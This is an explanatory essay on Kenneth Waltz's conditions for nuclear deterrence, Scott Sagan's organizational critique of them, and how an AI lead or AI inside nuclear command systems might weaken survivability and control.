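# Waltz's conditions for nuclear stability and whether superhuman AI erodes them

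## Nuclear deterrence: the ideas needed to follow the dispute

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening nuclear punishment that would outweigh anything the attacker could gain. The great powers have fought no general war with one another since 1945. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz attributed this to nuclear weapons and to a world with only two great powers, and he expected the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries to make major war even less likely. His argument held only under certain conditions, above all that a state could still strike back after a nuclear attack. The dispute is over which of those conditions, if any, superhuman AI would remove. Superhuman AI here means AI that outperforms the best human experts at relevant tasks, including engineering, intelligence analysis and finding flaws in software.

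Waltz made his case in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) and returned to it in *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (1990). Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, had studied accidents and near misses in the American nuclear forces for *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He replied to Waltz in "The Perils of Proliferation" (1994), arguing that biases and fixed routines often keep military organizations from meeting Waltz's conditions. The two then debated in a joint book, also titled *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, which came out in 1995, with new editions in 2003 (2002 according to Sagan's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026)) and 2012. Michael Krepon, a veteran of arms control, wrote in *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), a post on Arms Control Wonk, that the fight was unfair because Waltz has to be right every time while Sagan needs to be right only once.

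### Strikes, motives and great powers

Defense blocks an attack, while deterrence discourages one through fear of punishment. France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its German border, to make invasion too difficult, but the forts gave France no means of punishing Germany at home. Britain's nuclear force comes close to pure deterrence. It has about 225 warheads for missiles on four submarines. The missiles could not stop a Russian warhead on its way to London, but the Russian government knows they could destroy Russian cities afterwards.

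A first strike is a nuclear attack launched before the other side has used its weapons, usually to disarm it. A second strike is retaliation with the weapons that survive. If Russia destroyed every American missile silo and bomber base at once, the American submarines at sea would remain. Each has room for 20 missiles. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that each missile normally carries four or five warheads, so one surviving submarine could fire 80 to 100 warheads in return. Most governments would consider that unacceptable damage, meaning harm that outweighs any likely gain from attacking. A first strike that misses even one submarine has therefore failed. Survivability is the chance that part of a force outlasts an attack and can still be used.

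Counterforce attacks target the enemy's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. American planners in the Cold War valued land-based missiles partly because they could hit Soviet silos and command posts quickly and accurately, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). Counterforce does not require nuclear warheads. In 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's strategic bombers, and Kristensen and Korda estimated the fleet afterwards at about 60 aircraft, down from around 67. Ukraine wanted to stop conventional raids on its territory, but the same aircraft carry nuclear cruise missiles. A state that could disable a rival's whole nuclear arsenal without suffering unacceptable retaliation would have nuclear primacy.

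Waltz distinguished two reasons a government may strike first. In a preventive war, a state attacks a rival before the rival grows strong enough to be dangerous. His example is the planning before 1914, when Germany's Schlieffen Plan called for beating France before Russia could mobilize its much larger army. In a preemptive strike, a state attacks because it fears the other side is about to. Israel's destruction of Egypt's air force on the ground in June 1967 is the usual example, though historians still argue over whether Egypt meant to attack. Preemption has little to do with who is stronger overall. Waltz explained that if each of two countries could destroy the other's forces in one surprise attack, both have reason to go first, if only because each expects the other to reason the same way.

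Europe before 1914 was multipolar, with several great powers and alliances that could shift. The Cold War was bipolar. Waltz illustrated the difference with military spending in 1978, when the Soviet Union accounted for over 90 percent of the Warsaw Treaty Organization's total and the United States for about 60 percent of NATO's. Each depended mainly on itself and could lose an ally without upsetting the balance of power. Waltz also counted economic, political and geographic strength when judging whether a state was a pole, so he regarded Britain and France as lesser powers despite their nuclear weapons.

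### Where the weapons are

The United States keeps its long-range nuclear weapons in a "triad" of 400 land-based missiles, up to 280 submarine-launched missiles and 65 bombers, while Britain relies on submarines alone and France on submarines and aircraft.

A silo is a hardened shaft in the ground that holds a missile. Satellites can photograph silos, so their protection comes from concrete and numbers rather than secrecy. The US Department of Defense's *U.S. Nuclear Triad* explains that the American silos are so far apart that an enemy would have to mount a large-scale attack to defeat them. Each American land-based missile now carries a single warhead, which also favors the defender, because an attacker must use at least one accurate warhead to destroy each missile, and probably more to be sure.

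Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, called road-mobile launchers, which survive by hiding and moving. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said in an interview with the research group 80,000 Hours that crews park under netting or bridges or in tunnels, and do not stay long in one place. An enemy who finds a truck knows its location only until it moves. The United States has no such launchers, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, said in the same interview that Americans would not have tolerated nuclear missiles on their highways.

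Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Winter-Levy gave three reasons. First, the search area is tens of millions of square miles. Second, seawater blocks radar almost completely, so hunters rely mainly on sound, and only low-frequency sound travels far. Third, builders design the propeller, hull and machinery to be so quiet that nuclear submarines have bumped into each other underwater. A submarine can also stay submerged for months. The United States, Russia, Britain and France adopted missile submarines early, and China now has six and India three.

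Bombers are easy targets on the ground, as the Ukrainian drones demonstrated, but commanders can protect them by scattering them among airfields or sending them into the air on warning. During 2025 Russia spread many of its bombers over three airbases beyond the two where it normally keeps them. If the alarm was false or the crisis passes, commanders can call bombers back, which they can't do with ballistic missiles.

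An attacker facing a state with all three kinds of force has to solve three unrelated problems at the same time. A breakthrough in tracking submarines would not help it destroy silos, and a more accurate warhead is no use against a truck whose location is unknown.

### From sensor to launch order

Weapons that survive an attack deter nobody unless someone can order their use. Nuclear command and control covers the sensors, communications, people and procedures that detect an attack, decide on a response and carry orders to the forces. The American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites estimates that it comprises 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. It has to keep working during and after an attack, but it also has to prevent any unauthorized or accidental use, and these two duties are in tension.

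The chain begins with satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch. Ground radars then look for the missile itself. Russia and the United States both require two independent methods of detection to agree before they treat an attack as real, because either kind of sensor can be fooled. A single fault that disabled both, called a common-mode failure, would defeat this safeguard. If the two methods agree, the U.S. president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense and other defense leaders, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) describes. The president may hear advice but alone has the authority to order nuclear use. The military must then transmit the order to the launch crews.

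A missile from Russia needs about half an hour to reach the United States. Detecting it and carrying out a launch take up much of that time, and analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. This limit applies only to a government that wants to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. A government that trusts its submarines to survive an attack can wait to see whether the warheads are real. Some outside analysts want the United States to give up the option of launching on warning because a rushed decision is more likely to be wrong.

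China may be moving the other way. For decades it stored warheads apart from missiles, which made a quick launch impossible. The US Defense Department now believes that Chinese satellites can spot an incoming intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of its launch and alert a command center in three to four minutes, probably soon enough for China to fire back before the first impact.

### The nine arsenals

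Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026 are the most recent full set. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces, while stored ones would need some preparation before use. The last column adds retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| State | Deployed | Stored | Usable stockpile | Total with retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
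| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 178 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 5,733 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The table's figures are somewhat less precise than they look. The American figure builds on numbers the US government has released, but Kristensen, Korda and colleagues call several of the others highly uncertain in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (2025, since updated), and the figures for the small Chinese and Indian deployments are informed guesses. Governments are also releasing less information. In 2023 Russia and the United States stopped exchanging the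 public data on deployed long-range warheads and launchers that New START required. The treaty, the last one limiting those forces, expired in February 2026. France stopped publishing the size of its arsenal, also in 2026.

Russia and the United States hold about 83 percent of the world's usable nuclear warheads, so by that measure the world still looks bipolar. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), China will have only about a quarter as many warheads as either country even if it passes 1,000 by 2030. By economic weight, however, the two leading powers are the United States and China. Waltz's test for bipolarity covered more than warheads, so whether the label still fits is open to dispute.

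### AI in December 2026, and two separate questions

AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they work as agents, planning and carrying out long series of steps with little supervision. They have settled famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Closer to military use, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error had given the models extra initial access. Finding a submarine is a different sort of task because it depends on what sensors can detect through seawater as well as on how well the data is analyzed.

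AI could disturb nuclear peace in two ways that people often confuse. The first is an AI lead, a gap between rival states large enough to affect what each can design, build, find or break into. Lalwani and Winter-Levy describe three ways the leading state might remove its rival's ability to retaliate: destroy all the rival's weapons in one strike, cut its command network so that no launch order gets through, or build missile defenses good enough to stop whatever it fires back. The danger in this case comes from the leading state's strength, and it bears most directly on Waltz's requirement that the ability to retaliate survive.

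The other is the use of AI inside a state's own nuclear command, such as to read warning data or advise a president who has ten minutes to decide. The danger here is an error within the state's own system, which is closer to Sagan's concerns. Governments disclose very little about this use. Kristensen and Korda report a general assumption that, for now, AI mainly supports these systems by predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and doing routine monitoring of the forces, and that states keep it away from launch authority, targeting and advice in a crisis.

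Either problem could occur without the other. A rival's AI might take away a country's ability to retaliate even if that country's own command network ran on software from the 1980s, and two countries with equally capable AI might both hand their warning systems to machines that make the same mistake. But the first problem can also lead to the second. A government that believes its missiles have become easy to find will want to decide faster, and giving AI more of the work is one way to do that.

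## Why Waltz thought nuclear weapons and two great powers keep the peace

Only 21 years passed between the end of the First World War and the start of the Second. By 1980 the major powers had gone 35 years without a third, and Waltz set out to explain why in his 1981 paper. He defined peace narrowly, as the absence of general war among the major states, because smaller wars had continued and the great powers had fought in some of them. He looked for large features of the postwar world that earlier periods had lacked and found two, bipolarity and nuclear weapons.

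Waltz developed these explanations at different times. His 1964 essay "The Stability of a Bipolar World" and his 1979 book *Theory of International Politics* explained peace mainly by the number of great powers. In the book he noted that the world was already bipolar in the late 1940s, when the United States had few atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none, so nuclear weapons could not have made it bipolar. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988) he conceded that bipolarity alone could hardly account for the long peace. He thought Washington and Moscow distrusted each other so deeply that in earlier times one of their crises might well have led to war. In his 1990 article he concentrated on nuclear weapons. He disputed the common beliefs that deterrence is highly problematic and that its failure would mean Armageddon, and argued that nuclear weapons offer states security at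 a reasonable cost.

Both explanations begin with the absence of any government above the states, which theorists of international politics call anarchy. Each state must look after its own security, and whatever it does to feel safer tends to alarm its neighbors. Waltz thought this was enough to keep war recurring even if no state wanted power for its own sake. He therefore did not expect anyone to remove the causes of war and asked instead what makes it rarer. His general answer was that states fight less when the likely losses rise relative to the gains.

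### Two great powers

A state that fears a rival can build up its own forces or look for allies. Waltz called these internal and external balancing, and he considered internal balancing more reliable. A government that depends on allies has to guess whether they will fight, how well they will fight together and whether they will change sides. With several great powers, every government has to make these guesses about every other. The two Cold War superpowers could mostly avoid such guesses because their allies added relatively little to their strength. West Germany, NATO's second-largest military spender, accounted for only 11.5 percent of the alliance's military spending in 1978.

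A government that depends on allies also loses control over its own policy. Waltz compared 1914 with the Suez crisis of 1956. In 1914 Germany had to follow if Austria-Hungary marched, because its ally's collapse would have left it alone in the middle of Europe. Russia had to follow France for a similar reason. The weaker or more adventurous partner could decide for its whole side. In 1956 Britain and France attacked Egypt and tried to present the United States with an accomplished fact, much as Austria-Hungary had done to Germany. Washington disowned the operation and put heavy financial pressure on Britain, which it could do because American security did not depend on either ally.

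Two great powers also know where to look for danger. With five, each can hope that another will deal with a threat, and an ambitious state can try to gain ground without alarming enough of the others to unite them. Neville Chamberlain could describe Czechoslovakia in 1938 as a faraway country about which the British knew nothing, but Waltz argued that Harry Truman could not say the same of Korea in 1950, because any Soviet gain looked like an American loss. Waltz thought the frequent crises of the Cold War were a healthy sign, because a crisis happens when one state resists a change that another is trying to make. If interests conflict and nobody resists, trouble builds up.

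Waltz accepted that such alertness leads to overreaction. Two powers that watch each other constantly will buy weapons they don't need and fight wars in places that matter little. He preferred this to miscalculation, the typical error of a multipolar world, because overreaction at worst wastes some money and causes some limited wars, while miscalculation can let events run on until the great powers are at war. This comparison holds only if limited wars stay limited. Having only two great powers doesn't guarantee that, so Waltz's argument also depends on the fear of nuclear weapons to prevent escalation.

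Waltz also had to show that the spread of nuclear weapons would not create new great powers and so destroy bipolarity. He gave two reasons why middle-sized states could not pool their arsenals to tilt the balance. First, the quality of warheads, sensors and command systems matters more than the number of weapons, so combining small forces achieves little. Second, using nuclear weapons may be suicidal, and no government will leave that decision to a partner, as Charles de Gaulle had insisted when France built its own force. To become a great power, a state would need not only nuclear weapons but also resources on the scale of the United States, which then made roughly 25 percent of the world's goods, or the Soviet Union, which produced about half as much as the United States.

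Bipolarity ended when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Waltz (2000) still held that uncertainty about relative strength increases with the number of great powers, and he treated the change in weaponry and the change in polarity as separate events. During Barack Obama's presidency, he argued in The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?* that only nuclear weapons could dissuade the United States, by then the one dominant power, from imposing its will on others. He therefore still thought that bipolarity helped to keep the peace, but that nuclear deterrence could work without it.

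### What nuclear weapons add

Before 1945, sane leaders could gamble on war because they thought they might win and expected any defeat to be distant, limited and bearable. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War expecting to beat Russia easily, and Waltz cited their vague plans and scant information as evidence of how carelessly governments act when they expect few losses. In 1914 Germany and France each hoped for victory although they thought their forces were evenly matched. Japan's plan in 1941 depended on a series of unlikely events: Japan would seize enough resources to continue its conquest of China and then defend a limited perimeter, Germany would defeat the Soviet Union, and the United States would tire of the war within a year or two and accept a compromise.

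Nuclear weapons make a war dangerous to win as well as unbearable to lose. A state can use them to punish an enemy whose army it has not beaten, a point Waltz took from the strategist Thomas Schelling. An attacker runs more risk when it is winning than when it has stalled, because the victim has more reason to retaliate as its losses mount. Countries also have less need to fight for territory to keep enemies at a distance, as they once did, if they can punish any invader. And people usually care more about keeping their own land than a foreign government cares about taking it, which makes the defender's threat to retaliate easier to believe.

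For most of history, great powers fought more wars than minor states did. Waltz thought nuclear weapons had reversed this, leaving war increasingly to poor and weak states. He wrote that the probability of major war among states with nuclear weapons "approaches zero". He based this judgment on the logic of deterrence and about four decades of experience with only a handful of nuclear states, not on a calculation.

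### Strength and damage: two calculations

Waltz believed that wars often begin in miscalculation, and that both bipolarity and nuclear weapons make calculation simpler. Bipolarity makes relative strength easier to judge, because each great power has to measure only itself and one opponent. Nuclear weapons make the damage from a war easier to judge, so even a leader who doesn't know which side is stronger can see that war might destroy the country.

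The nuclear strategist and naval historian Bernard Brodie explained why relative strength loses its importance. When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, its longer-range guns made every older battleship obsolete, because battleships fight other battleships. A missile aimed at a city does not have to outfight the enemy's missiles. In Brodie's words, which Waltz quoted, "Weapons that do not have to fight their like do not become useless" when better ones appear. An old missile can still destroy Moscow after the Soviet Union has built a new one. Waltz added that weapons do have to survive their like, which he called a much simpler problem. Much of his argument depends on this claim, because a more accurate enemy missile may destroy an older one in its silo, even though it does not make the older one obsolete.

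Waltz called conventional weapons relative and nuclear weapons absolute. An army's strength depends on the strength of the army it faces, but a nuclear force only needs to be able to retaliate after an attack. Once it can, extra warheads add no security and pose no further threat. Waltz thought it made no difference that the United States had about 10,000 warheads in 1981 to the Soviet Union's 6,000. He cited an estimate that the best attack the Soviet Union could mount in the mid-1980s would still leave the United States with about 6,400 warheads. A thousand warheads, roughly the load of six submarines, could destroy about 75 percent of Soviet industrial targets.

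The two calculations are separate, so governments can be sure of one and unsure of the other. In a world of nine nuclear states, governments may find it very hard to judge which coalition is stronger and still have no doubt about what a few warheads would do to their capitals. Two great powers might know each other's forces in detail, but if one built a shield that could stop an unknown share of incoming missiles, neither could be sure how much damage a war would do.

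### What a deterrent force has to do

In 1958 Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, warned in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that the United States was confusing deterrence with matching the enemy's weapons. Even a large arsenal deters nobody if a surprise attack can destroy it, and one obsolete bomb dropped from an obsolete bomber might wreck many modern jets and missiles on the ground. He argued that deterrence means the ability to strike second. Waltz agreed with this definition but disputed Wohlstetter's belief that the ability is hard to get and easy to lose.

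Waltz set three physical requirements for a deterrent force. Part of it must appear able to survive an attack and launch one of its own. Its survival must not depend on firing early in response to what may be a false alarm. And its weapons must be impossible to set off by accident or without authority. He thought even poor countries could meet all three.

Waltz argued that to count on destroying a state's nuclear force, an attacker would have to be sure that the victim had few warheads, that it knew their exact number and locations, and that the victim would not move or fire them before the attack arrived. Nuclear weapons are fairly small and light, and Waltz remarked that people who worry about terrorists hiding a bomb can hardly claim that a state is unable to hide one. A small country might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its enemies suspect that it had more. Egypt in 1981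 could not tell whether Israel had no warheads, ten or twenty. Waltz deliberately required that a force "appear" able to survive, since an attacker acts on what it believes. A force that only seems well hidden therefore deters as well as one that is, until an enemy discovers the truth.

The requirement about early firing rules out any force that must launch within minutes to avoid being destroyed, even if that force frightens the enemy. At the time, many Americans feared that Soviet missiles could soon destroy most American missile silos. Waltz replied that thousands of warheads at sea and in the air would remain. He added that Soviet leaders could not be sure the United States wouldn't launch on warning. This second point is in some tension with the requirement, because the same quick launch that adds to an attacker's doubts could also start a war by mistake. His position is consistent only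 if a government can keep launch on warning as an option without depending on it.

His case on accidents and unauthorized use is thinner. He expected new nuclear states to take good care of their weapons because they have every reason to, and because a country able to build or maintain a bomb must have skilled scientists and technicians. He observed that the existing nuclear powers had kept control of their early, crude arsenals even when their relations were most bitter. He answered the objection that hiding and scattering weapons makes them harder to control by saying that this is a problem of large arsenals, which small states neither have nor need. Throughout, he infers that states will control their weapons because they want to. Sagan's reply starts from this inference and focuses on the organizations that manage the weapons.

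### How much damage is enough

A surviving force deters only if it can do unacceptable damage. Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, variously estimated that the United States had to be able to destroy a fifth to a fourth of the Soviet Union's population and half to two-thirds of its industry to deter it. Waltz called such estimates absurdly high. He asked whether Libya would try to destroy Israel's nuclear weapons if two surviving bombs might fall on Tripoli and Benghazi, and what would be left of Israel without Tel Aviv and Haifa.

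He also thought McNamara had asked the wrong question. A fixed threshold doesn't describe how a threatened leader thinks, though it may help a defense department decide how many missiles to buy. Leaders hold back because they can't know how much damage they will suffer and can do little to limit it once the warheads are launched. Waltz argued that when the question is whether they will lose one city or two, or two cities or ten, leaders stop weighing the risk and look for a way to avoid it. He still accepted that a state needs some minimum capability, although nobody can specify it precisely.

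Waltz used China and the Soviet Union to test whether a weak state could deter a strong one. An analyst writing under the name Justin Galen had estimated in 1979 that China had 120 to 160 medium- and intermediate-range missiles of doubtful reliability and 80 obsolete bombers, and thought the Soviet Union had almost certainly located virtually all of them. Waltz replied that "virtually all" was not good enough for a Soviet leader who stood to lose Vladivostok, Novosibirsk and Tomsk and could not be sure Moscow would be spared. Geoffrey Kemp, another analyst, had concluded in 1974 that China could probably strike on the scale of the ten largest Soviet cities, which held about 25 percent of the country's industry. Waltz considered this ample, though it was only half of McNamara's lower figure for industry.

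His other case is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The US Tactical Air Command promised that an air strike would destroy 90 percent of the Soviet missiles on the island but would not guarantee 100 percent. Waltz thought the remaining 10 percent ruled out the attack. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review in The National Interest of his book with Sagan, agrees that the fear of surviving missiles restrained Washington, but says the United States would probably have invaded Cuba anyway without a settlement.

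### Why a mere chance of retaliation deters

Waltz wrote that peace is safer when leaders can foresee the results of a war, and also that deterrence requires uncertainty about the enemy's response. These claims are compatible because they concern different events. Leaders must be nearly certain that retaliation would bring ruin if the warheads arrived, but they can remain in doubt about whether the victim would retaliate at all.

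He needed this distinction because of an old worry about deterrence. After an attack, retaliation no longer prevents anything and may bring more warheads in return, so a ruthless enemy might gamble that the victim would hold back. Schelling's answer was a "threat that leaves something to chance", since no government can be sure that another will act sensibly after such a blow. Waltz focused on the attacker instead. He wrote that a country can sensibly attack in a conventional world if it thinks success is probable, but in a nuclear world only if it thinks success is assured.

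A simple inequality, which is not in Waltz's work, makes the point exact. Let G be the attacker's gain if the victim does not retaliate, L the attacker's net loss if it does, and q the chance of ruinous retaliation. Staying at peace counts as zero. The expected result of attacking is (1 − q)G − qL, which is positive only if

q < G/(G + L).

In a conventional war where the possible loss is about as large as the possible gain, the threshold is one half, so a government that thinks it will probably win may attack. If the loss is 100 times the gain, with G = 1 and L = 100, the threshold falls to 1/101, or about 1 percent. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the attacker is about 99 percent sure of escaping retaliation. Doubling the loss to 200 lowers the threshold by only about half a percentage point. A government therefore needs only a rough idea of the damage, which is why Waltz cared so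 little about counting warheads.

The chance q depends on whether any weapons survive, whether a launch order reaches them, whether someone gives that order and whether the warheads get through. Suppose the victim has ten missiles, and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one missile survives is about 65 percent. To get that below 1 percent, the attacker would need about a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each missile.

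The threshold rises if the attacker fears being struck first. If it sees a chance p that the other side will strike while it waits, and it would also lose L in such a strike, the threshold becomes (G + pL)/(G + L). With the same numbers, a p of 10 percent raises it from 1 percent to about 11 percent, and a p of 50 percent raises it to just over 50 percent. A chance of retaliation that would deter an attack in ordinary times may therefore be too low to deter one in a crisis. Survivable forces keep q high, and they also keep p low by giving the other side little reason to strike.

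Waltz treated two motives for a Soviet first strike differently. Wohlstetter had imagined Soviet leaders striking first to save a collapsing regime, and Waltz called it silly to think they would attack the United States because of revolt at home. He did not call it silly to think they might attack because they believed the Americans were about to strike. He answered that concern by arguing that other governments also act, and that none of them would want to frighten a nuclear state that was already desperate.

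A reviewer in The National Interest objected that Waltz usually describes an attacker who decides and a defender who threatens, while many wars grow out of disputes in which each side thinks it is defending something and expects the other to give way. In 1939, for example, Britain and Germany did not want war with each other, but neither would yield over Poland. If both sides accept Waltz's view that nuclear weapons make everyone cautious, each may conclude that it can safely push harder. Disputes then become contests in taking risks, which favor the more reckless side.

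Waltz's partial answer was that the side with more at stake will usually be more determined, and that both sides can usually tell which side that is. This is convincing when one country's homeland is in danger, but less so in a place such as Berlin, where both sides could claim vital interests.

### Small arsenals and slow spread

If a few survivable warheads are enough, a small state can deter a large one, and Waltz thought weak states might even find it easier to make their threats believable. A great power has to persuade its enemies that it would risk its own cities for an ally, whereas a small state is protecting only itself and could lose everything quickly in a conventional war, so an enemy can readily believe it would use its warheads as a last resort. He also expected nuclear weapons to spare poor countries some of the cost of conventional arms races, citing Pakistan, which could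 not match India's army without ruining itself. In a later edition of the joint book, he argued that even small conventional forces equal large ones, because nobody can use the large ones against a nuclear power.

Waltz counted seven nuclear states in 1981, including India and Israel, and expected ten, twelve or eighteen eventually. He wrote that gradual spread is better than either no spread or rapid spread. In his view, rapid change may be destabilizing, while slow change gives governments time to learn what nuclear weapons will not let them do. He did not say how fast would be too fast, but said a doubling within the decade would surprise him. Only Pakistan and North Korea have since become nuclear states and remained so, so the spread has been gradual, as he preferred.

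Waltz's discussion of preventive war suggests a more specific reason to prefer nuclear weapons to spread slowly. A rival can attack a nuclear program before it has produced any bombs, as Israel did when it struck Iraq's reactor in June 1981. Waltz thought such attacks accomplish little, because the victim can rebuild in greater secrecy and the attacker must then strike again or occupy the country. Once the program might have produced even one usable bomb, an attack becomes far more dangerous. Each new nuclear state therefore passes through a period in which its enemies may see a last chance to stop it. If many states entered that period together, several governments would have to decide at once whether to attack.

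Waltz also expected a failure of deterrence to be less disastrous than most people feared. He thought a few warheads would sober the leaders on all sides and the fighting would die down quickly. In his view, a nuclear war between small states would be a regional catastrophe that the great powers had strong reason to stay out of. This is among the most speculative parts of his argument. The National Interest's reviewer thought it just as likely that a country hit by a few bombs would reply in kind or escalate, and no war between two nuclear-armed states has gone far enough to show who is right.

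### Where Waltz allowed exceptions

Waltz called the balance of terror between the superpowers indestructible in the conclusion to the 1981 paper, but his reasoning was more guarded. He wrote that new technology does not disturb the balance "short of an antiballistic missile (ABM) breakthrough". A good missile defense would undo Brodie's point, because missiles would have to beat the weapons sent up to stop them, much as battleships had to beat other battleships. Better technology could then make an old arsenal useless. Waltz saw no such breakthrough coming, but he did worry about what limited defenses might provoke. McNamara had proposed a $5 billion system in 1967 to guard against China, and Waltz thought the Soviet Union might have responded with a further buildup.

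The other major exception is when a state could gain the ability to disarm another in a first strike. Waltz wrote that force comparisons are irrelevant if no state can launch a disarming attack with high confidence. He repeated the condition in 1988, when he said that states can limit their arsenals as long as others cannot gain the ability to disarm them by improving their own forces. If others can gain that ability, the number and quality of forces matter again, and an arms race makes sense.

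The third exception is rapid change, which Waltz applied to the spread of weapons from country to country but not to technology. He thought military technology had advanced faster than ever since 1945 without upsetting the balance, because no advance had given either superpower an effective defense or a disarming strike.

Nuclear threats also do not cover every conflict. The United States could fight for years in Vietnam because neither victory nor defeat there would have changed the balance between the superpowers. Waltz doubted that Israel could use nuclear threats to protect occupied territory, since few would believe that it would risk national suicide for disputed land. Nuclear threats are also hard to apply when a government is in danger mainly from its own people. Limited wars remain possible in such cases because deterrence never covered them, not because it has broken down.

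Waltz dismissed the two technological exceptions based on what the superpowers could do in 1981. He was confident because of "the impossibility of one side destroying enough of the other side's missiles". That impossibility depends on sensors, accuracy and hiding places, so a large enough change in technology could end it.

### Seven conditions for nuclear peace

Waltz stated three of his seven conditions as formal requirements and scattered the other four through his reasoning. Some of the seven matter more than others.

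1. Survivability. Part of each nuclear force must appear able to outlast an attack and strike back. The attacker's belief is what counts, and an attack that would probably succeed is still too risky.
2. No need to fire early. A government must be able to wait out a possible false alarm without losing its ability to retaliate. Launch on warning may exist as an option, but the force must not depend on it.
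3. Control over use. Nobody may be able to fire the weapons by accident or without authority, and this has to remain true when commanders scatter and hide them.
4. Unacceptable damage. The surviving weapons must be able to reach their targets and do more harm than any likely gain is worth. A few cities may be enough, but an effective missile defense could remove the threat.
5. Simple calculation. Leaders must be able to judge relative strength, which is easier with two great powers, and to foresee the damage of a war, which nuclear weapons make easy. Waltz relied much more on their foresight about damage.
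6. Bipolarity. Two states far stronger than the rest rely on their own forces and know where the danger lies. In his later writing this is a help and no longer a requirement.
7. Slow change. Nuclear weapons must spread slowly enough for governments to learn the limits they impose. Waltz did not extend this condition to technology in general, so long as no advance produced an effective missile defense or a disarming first strike.

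## Sagan's reply: weapons are run by organizations

Sagan agreed with Waltz that states have every reason to take good care of their nuclear weapons, but he did not conclude that they will. In his chapter of their joint book, he wrote that Waltz had confused advice about what rational states should do with a prediction of what real states will do. Air forces, navies and rocket troops run the weapons, and each has its own habits, budget and career paths. A president who wants a safe and well-hidden arsenal gets one only if these organizations build it and run it safely and keep it hidden.

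Sagan's argument concerns ordinary officers doing their jobs, so it does not depend on bad leaders or on any particular culture. Earlier critics had worried that some leaders might be too foolish or unstable for deterrence to work, and Waltz suspected many of these critics of looking down on non-Western countries. Sagan took most of his evidence from the United States, partly because more is available there and partly because the American case should be the hardest for his theory. American forces are highly professional and under firm civilian control, so he expected any failures he found there to be worse elsewhere.

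### Routines and rivalries

Sagan drew two ideas from research on large organizations. One is bounded rationality, which means that people try to act sensibly but cannot gather and weigh all the information they need, so they rely on shortcuts. Standard procedures let thousands of people coordinate, but people often keep following them after circumstances change. Staff look for problems where they were trained to look, and they often accept the first solution that is good enough. They may also start to pursue whatever they measure and forget what the measure was for, which Sagan calls goal displacement. For example, a bomber command that judges itself by how many aircraft are ready to take off can score well while parking them all where one raid would destroy them.

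The other idea is that every large organization contains groups with conflicting interests. The sociologist Charles Perrow observed that sales and production departments quarrel in all firms, as do doctors, nurses and administrators in hospitals. The interests of a missile crew and its headquarters also differ, as do those of a navy and an air force. Each group may act rationally to protect its size, money and independence and still make the country less safe.

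With these ideas Sagan questioned whether real states would meet three requirements for stable deterrence. A state must not start a preventive war while its rival is still building an arsenal. Both states need forces that can survive a first strike and then do unacceptable damage. Neither arsenal must be prone to accidental or unauthorized use. Waltz had discussed preventive war but had not made its absence a formal requirement. He also had a separate requirement that a force not depend on firing early, which Sagan's list covers indirectly. As Knopf explained in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* (2002), a state whose weapons can survive an attack does not need to launch them on a warning that may be false.

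### Preventive war

Waltz thought that no sensible government would attack a rival that might have even a rudimentary nuclear arsenal. Sagan expected military officers to disagree. Because of who chooses a military career and how training shapes them, officers tend to think war is likely in the long run, so "better now than later" appeals to them. They define victory as beating the enemy's forces and give less weight to diplomatic or moral costs. They like offensive plans because attacking lets them fight the war they have rehearsed. They also regard running the postwar world as the politicians' job.

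In the crises of the early Cold War, American officers and civilians mostly gave the same advice. After China entered the Korean War in November 1950, both groups recommended against using the atomic bomb in Korea. But officers and civilians disagreed about preventive war. Truman rejected it publicly in 1950 and fired Major General Orvil Anderson, the commandant of the Air War College, for advocating it to the press, but senior officers continued to favor it in private. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining, the Air Force chief of staff, warned the Joint Chiefs of Staff in a memorandum called "The Coming National Crisis" that the Soviet Union would soon have enough nuclear weapons to leave American survival to "the whims of a small group of proven barbarians". If other measures failed before then, he wanted the country to be ready to make decisions that might involve general war.

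In 1953 and 1954, the Air War College developed a plan along these lines called Project Control. The United States would take control of Soviet airspace and threaten massive bombing unless the Soviet Union withdrew its troops from Eastern Europe and ended its alliance with China. State Department officials complained that this was "simply another version of preventive war". In November 1954, Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the National Security Council that the chiefs could guarantee success in a nuclear war only if it came before the Soviet Union achieved "atomic plenty".

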